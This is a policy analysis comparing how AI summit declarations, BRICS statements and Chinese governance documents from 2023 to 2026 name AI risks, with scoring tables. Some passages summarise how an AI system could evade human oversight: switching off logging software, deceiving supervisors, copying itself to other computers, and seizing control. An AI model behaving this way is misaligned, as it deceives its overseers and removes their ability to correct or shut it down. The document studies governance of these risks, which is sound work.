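| Bias and rights | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Jobs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
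| Concentration | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The code scores 3 on those risks because the governments asked for testing on each one, although the companies have to do it. The ministers' 3 for disinformation is more generous because it is based on a plan to continue expert discussions about detecting deceptive AI-generated content.

The code scores 1 for loss of control because it mentions self-replication, which points towards the risk without naming it. A reader who regards self-replication as a form of loss of control would have to give it a 3, since under the code, developers should test for it. A 2 would be hard to justify. The chair's statement of October 2026 would score at least 2, but it is not in the table because the governments did not endorse it jointly.

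## The Seoul texts of 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. The summit produced three texts, each endorsed by a different group.

| Text | Who put their names to it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of the G7 states, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU | Shared goals, and an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes |
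| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies at first | Limits that companies set for their own models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU | Severe risks from frontier AI, and how to recognise them |

The leaders' declaration is the vaguest of the three about risks. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, refers to a "broad range of risks from AI" without naming one. The leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", back the G7's Hiroshima code, and promise to protect democratic values and the rule of law. A senior South Korean official had predicted "noticeable progress" on defining the risks, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). That progress came a day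 later in the ministers' statement.

### What China did

The hosts did not invite China to the online leaders' session. A South Korean presidential official explained that the invitations had been discussed mainly among those who attended the previous year's summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Since China had been at Bletchley, the explanation works only if the official meant the smaller leaders' meeting there. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* supports that reading, reporting that the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' part. The official did not explain why the hosts kept to that precedent.

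China attended the ministers' session. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, including China but not Russia. China is the only one of the 20 that did not endorse the ministerial statement. Eight countries that are not on the list, among them Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico, did endorse it, so a government could evidently do so without sending a minister. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists China among the main participants but not among the governments that adopted the text.

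Neither host explained why China did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* notes that China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but does not point out that China is missing from the signatories. The Independent reported that China had not signed, also without an explanation. China may have refused the text, asked for changes and not got them, or never tried to join.

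The statement's provisions on testing may help explain why China did not sign. The ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, and they gave AI safety institutes a central place in joint testing. China had no national institute at the time, and outside evaluation of Chinese models would have been a sensitive subject. The wording on values is a less likely obstacle, because the statement does not mention democratic values, which make the G7's code awkward for Beijing, and its references to human rights are no stronger than those China had accepted at Bletchley. The passage on AI evading human oversight is also a less likely obstacle, because a Chinese standards committee named loss of control in its own framework that September.

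### The passage on severe risks

The ministers identified two kinds of severe risk. The first is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The word "meaningfully" sets a threshold, since almost any chemistry textbook gives a little help. The clause covers only terrorists and other non-state groups, which suits governments because a state that used AI in its own weapons programme would fall outside it. The ministers do go on to cite the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The clause does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

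The second severe risk is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers listed several ways this could happen:

- Safeguard circumvention, where a system gets around the restrictions placed on it, for example by switching off the software that records its actions.
- Manipulation and deception, where it misleads the people supervising it.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, where it copies itself to other computers and changes how it works in order to keep running.

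The Seoul wording covers replication and adaptation only when "conducted without explicit human approval or permission". This fixes a weakness in the Hiroshima code, whose item on self-replicating models also covers routine engineering. The Seoul wording applies to a model that trains a smaller one without approval, but not to one that does so on an engineer's instructions.

The distinction between "capability", what a system can do, and "propensity", what it tends to do, is just as useful. A model might be able to deceive its supervisors but never do it, or might try often and be bad at it, and a tester would need different experiments to find out which. The ministers also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment", which separates harm that people intend from harm caused by a system pursuing something they did not intend.

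The Seoul Ministerial Statement described loss of control in more detail than any of the other declarations or codes from 2023 and 2024 compared here. The Bletchley Declaration referred only to "issues of control". The ministers in Seoul did not use the phrase "loss of control", however. They described how a system might escape supervision, but did not say that people might be unable to regain control of it. They wrote that such risks "could be posed", and called for more data on highly agentic systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

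Later declarations have mostly retreated from this. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 does not mention loss of control. The G7 chair's statement of October 2026 does, but nothing reported from it matches the Seoul list. The EU has gone further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers who follow the code are expected to assess and reduce that risk. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with one jurisdiction's law, the EU's AI Act, so it is not evidence of what rival governments would accept together.

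### The promise of thresholds

A risk threshold is the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to use without safeguards. For example, a model might reach a threshold if it could guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a pathogen they could not otherwise have made. The developer would then have to withhold the model or add protections, such as training it to refuse those requests and blocking attempts to get around the refusals.

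The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They meant to do this with companies, academics and civil society in time for the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said in the government's announcement that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set those "where risks become severe".

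The ministers stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so The Independent overstated the outcome when it reported that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. The ministers also did not agree what any government would do if a model crossed a threshold. A country could have adopted the proposals in full and still allowed the sale of such a model.

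The deadline passed without agreement on thresholds. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 sets none, and the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both backed the Seoul plan, did not endorse the statement. Thresholds remained mainly in company policies. Even the EU's code leaves developers to define their own levels of risk and to explain why they consider a given level acceptable. The failure to agree on thresholds is probably the most telling one in the Seoul record, because agreement would have obliged governments to say how much danger was too much, which they had avoided in the wording on severe risks.

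### The companies' commitments

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. One of them, the Beijing language model developer Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records three outcomes the companies are expected to achieve. Broadly, they promised to assess and manage the risks of their models, make someone in the company accountable for doing so, and be open with the public about their approach.

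Under the first of these, each company decides when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and in extreme cases will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below that level, according to MLex (2025). This promise is firmer than any the governments made in Seoul, but each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, noted that the companies had not specified what the extreme risks were.

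The companies were supposed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before it opened, the UK government added more signatories, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to 20. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its 2025 survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 had signed the commitments. Twelve out of 20 is a respectable rate for a voluntary pledge, but the 12 include none of the Chinese companies whose participation made the list unusual.

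In December 2024 a domestic industry alliance announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, had agreed to a separate set of safety commitments, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The commitments cover frontier safety research and precautions for open-source models. They have no deadline, and Concordia AI found the details of implementation unclear. The signatures show that Chinese firms could publicly acknowledge severe risks without getting into trouble with their government, but not that the government shared their view.

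### The network of safety institutes

In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety, which would link the new government testing institutes. The annex listed optional forms of cooperation, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, tracking safety incidents and building tests together.

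Duffy and Fendorf reported that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, named the network's first participants as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU's AI Office. South Korea also pledged to create an institute, and the Americans planned a meeting in San Francisco later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. By the time the network met there in November 2024, Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea had joined.

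China was not a member of the network. It had no single national institute that could join, although Concordia AI found that the Beijing and Shanghai governments had each set up a safety laboratory in 2024, and that at least three government-backed institutions had published tests or evaluations of frontier risks. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, had argued in his speech to the ministers in Seoul for a testing network that covered all the main centres of frontier development, so that someone would notice a model approaching a dangerous level wherever it was built. He suggested deception and autonomous replication as possible international red lines. His argument is strong because a warning system that leaves out one of the two leading AI countries could miss dangerous models built there. But the network's members were planning to share sensitive information about models, and most of them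 were American allies.

In February 2025 several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit as a counterpart to the institutes in other countries, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but it is a coalition of existing organisations and did not bring China into the network.

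The network's members were moving away from the word "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a focus on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. It kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and was also given the job of assessing foreign AI systems and possible "malign" influence from them, which made it harder to imagine China joining a shared network. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes continued to test models under their new names, though they changed some of what they tested for.

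### Why the wording became more precise

China's absence looks like the natural explanation for the stronger language on control. Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the ministers' statement, though Ireland is unlikely to have blocked such language. Of the 27 countries on the ministers' list, 25 had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

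Leaving rivals out isn't enough to get precise wording. The leaders' declaration was the vaguest of the three texts, although its endorsers were all close partners of the United States and included neither China nor India. The G7's code, also written without China, is less precise about control than the ministers' statement.

Governments had also learned more by May 2024. The interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety had just come out, and several developers had begun to describe dangerous capabilities in terms that a tester could use. But the October 2023 draft of the Bletchley declaration already contained blunter language about control, which negotiators removed, so better evidence can't fully explain the change either. The most likely explanation is that the new evidence provided the vocabulary and the changed group of governments made it easier to adopt. However,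 one pair of summits is weak support for this, and nobody has shown that China was the government that objected in 2023.

India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, all now in BRICS, endorsed the passage on evading oversight, as did Saudi Arabia. Governments well beyond the G7 therefore accepted detailed language about loss of control. The Seoul texts do not show whether China or Russia would accept it too.

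### Naming levels

| Risk | Leaders' declaration | Ministerial statement | Basis in the ministerial statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 0 | 3 | Chemical and biological weapons, with a plan for thresholds |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | Mentions attacks on AI systems, not attacks that use them |
| Loss of control | 0 | 3 | Evasion of human oversight, with a plan for thresholds and safeguards |
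| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | 0 | No mention |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | No mention |
| Disinformation | 0 | 0 | No mention |
| Bias and rights | 1 | 1 | Privacy and human rights as principles |
| Jobs | 0 | 1 | Retraining of workers |
| Concentration | 1 | 1 | Wider access to AI resources, and help for developing countries |

The companies' commitments have no score because governments did not endorse them as their own.

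The two scores of 3 are based on a plan that produced no results, and a stricter reader could lower both to 2. I gave them a 3 because the scale measures what governments agreed to do, and the ministers tied the work on thresholds specifically to these risks. Cyber misuse and disinformation score zero, lower than for Bletchley, whose declaration named both. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications does list disinformation among the subjects of the ministers' second session in Seoul, along with AI's effects on the labour market.

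## The BRICS statement and China's own documents

China and Russia endorsed a joint text on AI at a BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. No Western government helped write it, so it is better evidence of the bloc's priorities than the Bletchley Declaration, which some BRICS members endorsed as Britain's guests. The leaders wrote at length about sovereignty, jobs and access to technology. They did not mention catastrophe or loss of control, although a Chinese standards committee had already warned that AI might try to seize control from people.

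### What the leaders agreed in Rio

The BRICS leaders issued their *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 6 July. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) describes it as the bloc's first leaders' level consensus document on the subject. According to Brazil's own account of the summit, D'Auria's *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*, 11 countries backed the main declaration. BRICS has ten confirmed members, so Brazil is presumably including Saudi Arabia, which has accepted an invitation to BRICS meetings but has never clearly confirmed that it has joined.

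Much of the statement is about who should make the rules. The leaders want the United Nations at the centre, and they write that fragmentation and duplication of governance efforts "must be avoided at all costs". They worry that a growing number of initiatives will weaken multilateralism, an indirect criticism of bodies such as the G7. They also defend digital sovereignty, meaning each country's right to regulate AI on its own territory and to build its own technology.

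The rest of the statement is mostly about access. The leaders call for cooperation to make AI technology and "critical components" easier to obtain, which in practice mostly means advanced chips. They ask that technical standards not become barriers for smaller companies and developing economies. They also encourage open-source development, in which developers publish a model so that others can run, study and change it. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, took the call for open source as the main news from the summit.

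The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command and control. We therefore cannot infer what BRICS governments think about those risks from their absence in the statement. The limit does not explain the other omissions, because neither a terrorist group that used a chatbot to make a pathogen nor a company that lost control of a model would be a military user.

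### Harms in daily use

The leaders name specific harms that people already encounter, such as job displacement, more intense work and threats to workers' dignity. They worry that relying too much on AI may affect how people think and make decisions. They want independent audits for bias, and fair payment when AI companies use copyrighted work. They warn that disinformation can manipulate public opinion, cause social unrest and reduce trust in institutions, and they plan tools to flag false content quickly.

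The BRICS leaders give a shorter list of malicious uses: "fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes, or data manipulation". The words "such as" introduce the list, so a government could argue that weapons also count, but the examples are all crimes that police deal with routinely. The leaders don't mention the CBRN weapons that worried the G7 and the ministers in Seoul.

The statement comes closest to addressing loss of control in a paragraph headed "Public Interest Comes First". The leaders want a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans", in which AI remains a tool for extending what people can do. Human control here means that people make the final decisions and someone is accountable. The leaders do not suggest that an AI system might resist human control. A hospital that let software reject patients without a doctor would violate the principle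 just as clearly as a laboratory whose model copied itself onto other computers.

A sentence near the end commits countries to addressing "both immediate and long-term risks", each in line with its own policies and security interests. "Long-term risks" could include loss of control, but it could also include unemployment, and each government may decide for itself what the phrase covers.

### AGI in few hands

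The statement has a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is unusual for a text by heads of government. The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but the leaders do not define it. Under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", they ask for ethical research and responsible deployment, with a view to economic growth. They warn that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could "exacerbate inequalities and create new forms of technological dependence", but not that it could become impossible to stop.

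This warning depends entirely on who owns the system. The same AGI would be a danger if two companies owned it and presumably a benefit if every country had it. Wider ownership would not reassure someone worried about loss of control, because a system that escapes its operators is dangerous whoever they are.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made the argument more bluntly at the summit, saying that AI should not belong to a privileged minority or become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The BRICS Science Academies (2026) also wrote that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms" and that this deepens the digital divide. Russia later repeated the complaint in its draft at the UN.

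The BRICS leaders took AI seriously and were judging which harms are most likely and most unjust. For most of their countries, the judgement is reasonable. For example, a ministry in Ethiopia that built its crop forecasts on a foreign model would have almost no influence over whether a laboratory in California keeps control of its next system. But the supplier could raise the price or withdraw the service, or the model might work badly in Amharic. The BRICS leaders had been warning about dependence for almost a year by the time Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 alarmed the G7.

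The suspicion also has some history behind it. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other parties. It has long called the treaty discriminatory. Controls on the most dangerous AI could easily follow the same pattern, with the countries that already have the technology deciding who else may build it. A government that expects this has reason to be wary of warnings of catastrophe even if it believes them.

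But leaving out biological weapons is hard to defend if the bloc judges AI risks by who would suffer from other people's decisions. A pathogen made with AI would probably kill the most people where hospitals are weakest, and few of those places would have helped build the model. The same goes for an AI system that nobody could shut down. By the bloc's own test of justice, both risks belong on the list alongside dependence.

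The two concerns also point to different remedies. Spreading AI widely, above all through open models, reduces dependence because a supplier cannot recall a model that users have already downloaded. But nobody else can either, and anyone who has the model can try to remove its safeguards. A government worried about bioweapons or loss of control might prefer fewer developers under closer supervision. Some measures serve both aims, such as giving poorer countries a say in how a few closely supervised developers behave, or access to their models on guaranteed terms. The BRICS leaders did not explore this conflict, and the G7 mostly has not either.

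The leaders also described the risk of concentration only as "serious challenges to sustainable development". They did not mention that a company or government that alone possessed AGI might be able to dominate everyone else, which would be a catastrophe by most definitions. China may have preferred this wording because it is one of the few countries where AI capability is concentrated. The phrase "a few actors" is vague enough for Beijing to read it as a reference to American companies.

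### The 2026 declaration

In September 2025, BRICS ministers recommitted themselves to carrying out the summit's decisions, including the AI statement, according to a joint media statement (BRICS, 2025). India took over the chair for 2026. In May, the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting failed to produce a joint statement because members were divided over the war in Iran (*Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*, 2026), so India issued a chair's text instead. Its passage on AI stressed growth and easier access to AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

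The leaders did agree on a declaration in New Delhi that September. It covers all BRICS business, so the fair comparison is with the general declaration from Rio, not the separate statement on AI.

| | Rio, July 2025 | New Delhi, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an opportunity | a "milestone opportunity" for development | "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development |
| Risks | governance should "mitigate potential risks" | none mentioned in the published summaries |
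| Whose needs | all countries | all countries, especially the Global South |
| Venue praised | the bloc's own AI statement | the World AI Conference in Shanghai |

The Rio wording is in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). For New Delhi, Zhang gives the phrase about opportunities, and People's Daily's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026) has a longer summary in Chinese. The summary is abridged, so it doesn't prove that the leaders dropped the reference to risks, but it suggests that Beijing wanted to emphasize opportunity to its readers.

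The clearest change is that the leaders praised the Shanghai conference, and the governance meeting held alongside it, for strengthening international cooperation on AI. India agreed to this as host, which is a little surprising because it had held its own AI summit in February.

Other parts of the declaration cover subjects relevant to AI without linking them to it. In the Chinese text published by The Beijing News, the leaders link the spread of disinformation to racism and hate speech. According to the People's Daily summary, they are concerned about the growing danger of nuclear conflict, but the summary does not relate this to AI. Six weeks after the summit, representatives of BRICS parliaments met in New Delhi and again asked for equitable access to AI for the Global South (IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026)).

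### What China writes alone

Xi Jinping announced China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Much of it reappears in the Rio statement. China calls for respect for sovereignty, a larger voice for developing countries and discussions at the UN about an international body for AI. It opposes technological monopolies and "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI.

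Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) is right about the politics, but less so about the risks. In the initiative, China asks developers to make sure that AI always stays under human control, and governments to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing it. It also urges major powers to be prudent with military AI. The Rio statement includes a softer version of the point about human control and omits the other two. The BRICS leaders also say far more than China did about jobs, copyright and the environment, which were Brazilian priorities.

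China released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, three weeks after Rio. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI, and cover infrastructure, data, open-source communities, and help for developing countries. In the one point on safety, China proposes risk assessments, tests, rules that vary with the level of risk, and sharing information about threats. These measures could apply to any danger, and the plan does not single out loss of control or weapons of mass destruction.

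China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* comes from the national standards committee for cybersecurity, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its first version, published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, makes it a guiding principle to prevent a loss of control that could threaten human survival and development.

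The Chinese document goes further than any declaration from Bletchley, Seoul or the G7 by explicitly linking loss of control to catastrophe, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole. It does not rule out an unexpected leap in AI's intelligence, after which a system might seek power and compete with people for control. It recommends, among other measures, that people make the final decisions at critical points and be able to intervene when a system misbehaves.

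Some of the list is less useful than the one from Seoul. The drafters list AI becoming self-aware as a risk, but no tester knows how to check for that, and a system could resist being shut down without any awareness. They are more practical about weapons, warning that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles to extremists. They want developers to keep the most sensitive material out of training data. Unlike the BRICS leaders, they also acknowledge that open models can pass on their flaws and help criminals build malicious ones.

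The framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore. But the committee that published it also writes China's cybersecurity standards, so the framework's vocabulary can end up in rules that companies have to follow. The committee published it in English as well as Chinese, evidently for foreign readers.

Conferences in China are weaker evidence of the government's position. In October 2026 Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, hosted a forum on global governance with AI on the agenda. The participants came from academia, business and the media as well as politics, according to Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" takes center stage at global governance talks* (2026). A common vision from such a forum can show which ideas its Chinese hosts like, but it does not commit the government as the 2023 initiative does.

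### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international body for AI at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in the city. That figure, from Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), appears to include China, for which the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure and calls the agreement a treaty.

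The description is fair, because the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation. That makes WAICO more formal than a summit or the G7's Friends Group. But a treaty can require very little of its members, and joining a body to promote cooperation does not commit a government to testing a model or withholding one.

Xinhua names five founding members besides China: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Its Chinese report, *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026), lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and a deputy head of Vladimir Putin's presidential office among the signatories, which suggests that the members took the occasion seriously. Laos and Indonesia also belong to the Friends Group that Japan runs for the G7's Hiroshima Process, so they at least have not changed sides by joining WAICO.

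WAICO has only a general mandate on safety. Under the agreement, it is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. Its reported aims name no particular risk and do not include testing, investigating incidents or setting limits on dangerous capabilities. WAICO could take up such work later, since "safe" is broad enough to allow it. For now, the organisation fits the Action Plan much better than the framework.

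It also sits awkwardly with the Rio statement, in which China and the other BRICS leaders insisted on avoiding any duplication. China responds that WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. The Rio text also accepts "complementary roles" for regional bodies. Even so, a new organisation headquartered in Shanghai gives China influence over AI governance that it would not have at the UN. The People's Daily summary of the New Delhi declaration praises the Shanghai conference but does not mention WAICO. A Chinese state newspaper is unlikely to have left out an endorsement, so the BRICS leaders probably gave none.

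### Why China's warning stayed out of the BRICS text

Timing does not explain the difference, because version 1.0 of the framework, published ten months before the Rio summit, already described AI seizing control from people. Version 2.0 came out two months after the summit.

Another member may have used a veto, but there is little sign of it. Five of the ten members had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and three of those later endorsed the Seoul passage on AI evading human oversight. Russia, Iran, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa had done neither, though the British hosts had not invited most of them to Bletchley.

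The type of document probably matters more. The framework is for engineers and regulators, who need to know what could go wrong. The Rio statement is for other governments and was meant to give the Global South a common position before UN negotiations. China's own diplomatic texts support this explanation. The 2023 initiative mentions human control only once, in a demand on developers, and the 2025 Action Plan does not warn of losing it. So the main contrast in 2025 was between China's technical documents and its diplomatic ones, whether it wrote those alone or with BRICS.

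China also has an interest in keeping the subjects separate. Its appeal to developing countries depends on offering them access to AI through open models, training and now WAICO. A warning that advanced AI could threaten human survival would raise the question of whether anyone should share it freely. It might also support the case for American restrictions on chip exports, which Washington defends on security grounds.

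By 2026 the separation was less clear. Xi himself called for measures to prevent loss of control, and he can raise the subject with Donald Trump without the consent of nine other governments. Zhang reports that China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit, so it will lead the drafting of the declaration. That will give Beijing a good chance to have the bloc name the risk, if it now wants to. A declaration that still treated AI only as an opportunity would suggest that China had chosen to leave the risk out rather than merely going along with Brazil and India.

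### Naming levels

| Risk | BRICS statement, July 2025 | China's initiative, October 2023 | China's Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyber misuse | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and rights | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Jobs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
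| Concentration | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The framework is guidance from one country's standards committee, so an "agreed action" in its scores means only a measure the committee recommends. The initiative's warnings about terrorists and military AI are too general to count towards any single heading. The Action Plan would score 0 on the first five rows.

For BRICS, cyber misuse was the hardest risk to score. The leaders want AI systems designed so that misuse can be detected and prevented, but they don't make anyone responsible for it, so it scores 2. Concentration scores 3 because they back their warning with cooperation on access to technology.

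The table has no column for the 2026 New Delhi declaration because a summary cannot show that the declaration omits a risk. WAICO's reported aims would score 0 on every risk except possibly concentration, where the word "fair" might just justify a 1.

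## From Paris to New Delhi: the AI summits of 2025 and 2026

France held the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, nine months after Seoul, and India held the fourth in New Delhi a year later. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France chose the name AI Action Summit and India chose AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk". Its endorsers included the United States, China and Russia, and it had more of them than any earlier summit text.

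### What governments agreed in Paris

India co-chaired the Paris summit. Its closing text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, and the endorsers set themselves six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
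- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- better coordination of international governance

They backed these with a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Energy was a new subject for the summits, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports.

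Severe risks get much less attention. The endorsers praise Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that evades human oversight, all of which governments had named at Bletchley or Seoul.

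Law Gazette counted 60 national governments among the endorsers of the Paris statement, plus the EU and the African Union, while other reports gave 61 countries. China endorsed it, although it had not joined the Seoul ministerial statement. It may have objected to Seoul's provisions on testing, since the Paris text refers repeatedly to human rights but doesn't call for outside evaluation of models. However, the Paris text also lacks Seoul's passage on AI evading oversight, so we can't tell from China's endorsement which of the two it had objected to.

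### Why the United States and Britain refused

The United States did not publish its objections, so the best evidence of them is the speech Vice-President JD Vance gave at the summit, three weeks after Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off" and wanted pro-growth policies to come before safety, according to BusinessCloud. He also told governments that partnering with cheap suppliers from authoritarian countries meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a strong free model.

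The wording may also have been a problem. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had questioned the text, which reportedly referred to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The US administration had just cancelled federal diversity programmes and announced its exit from the Paris climate agreement, so it was unlikely to endorse either term.

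Britain complained that the text did too little. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "agreed with much" of it but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and a better answer to "harder questions around national security". Five months later, a minister gave a member of the House of Lords the same two reasons in almost the same words (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

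Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" anything in the Paris statement that the government disagreed with. Britain's explanation became harder to accept when it endorsed the New Delhi text, which had no provisions on global governance and said less about safety than the statement it had refused. Ministers may have lowered their expectations within the year. But Britain and the United States have made the same choice on every summit declaration since 2023. This could be because Washington's position strongly influenced Britain's, or because the two are close allies who usually agree.

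### The New Delhi text, pillar by pillar

India organised its declaration around seven pillars, which it called chakras. Each pillar pairs some general aims with one or more voluntary initiatives.

| Pillar | What the governments favour | Attached initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable connectivity and access to AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, with open-source AI "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying projects that worked elsewhere |
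| Secure and trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging lessons on adoption |
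| Human capital | Skills, AI literacy and training for officials | Guiding principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable AI | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

The Charter and the two Commons are the most prominent of these. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the Charter as a framework for wider access to basic AI tools and for local innovation. A health ministry in Senegal could use the Impact Commons to find a diagnostic project from Kerala and adapt it. Neither the Charter nor the Impact Commons entitles the ministry to anything, such as computing time or a discount. The governments mostly "take note of" the initiatives, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without approving them. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs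 uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

In the pillar on secure and trusted AI, where a reader would expect to find dangers, the governments justify security by saying that it helps people adopt AI. They call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They consider it important to understand "the potential security aspects" better, but don't explain what these are aspects of. They also recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation.

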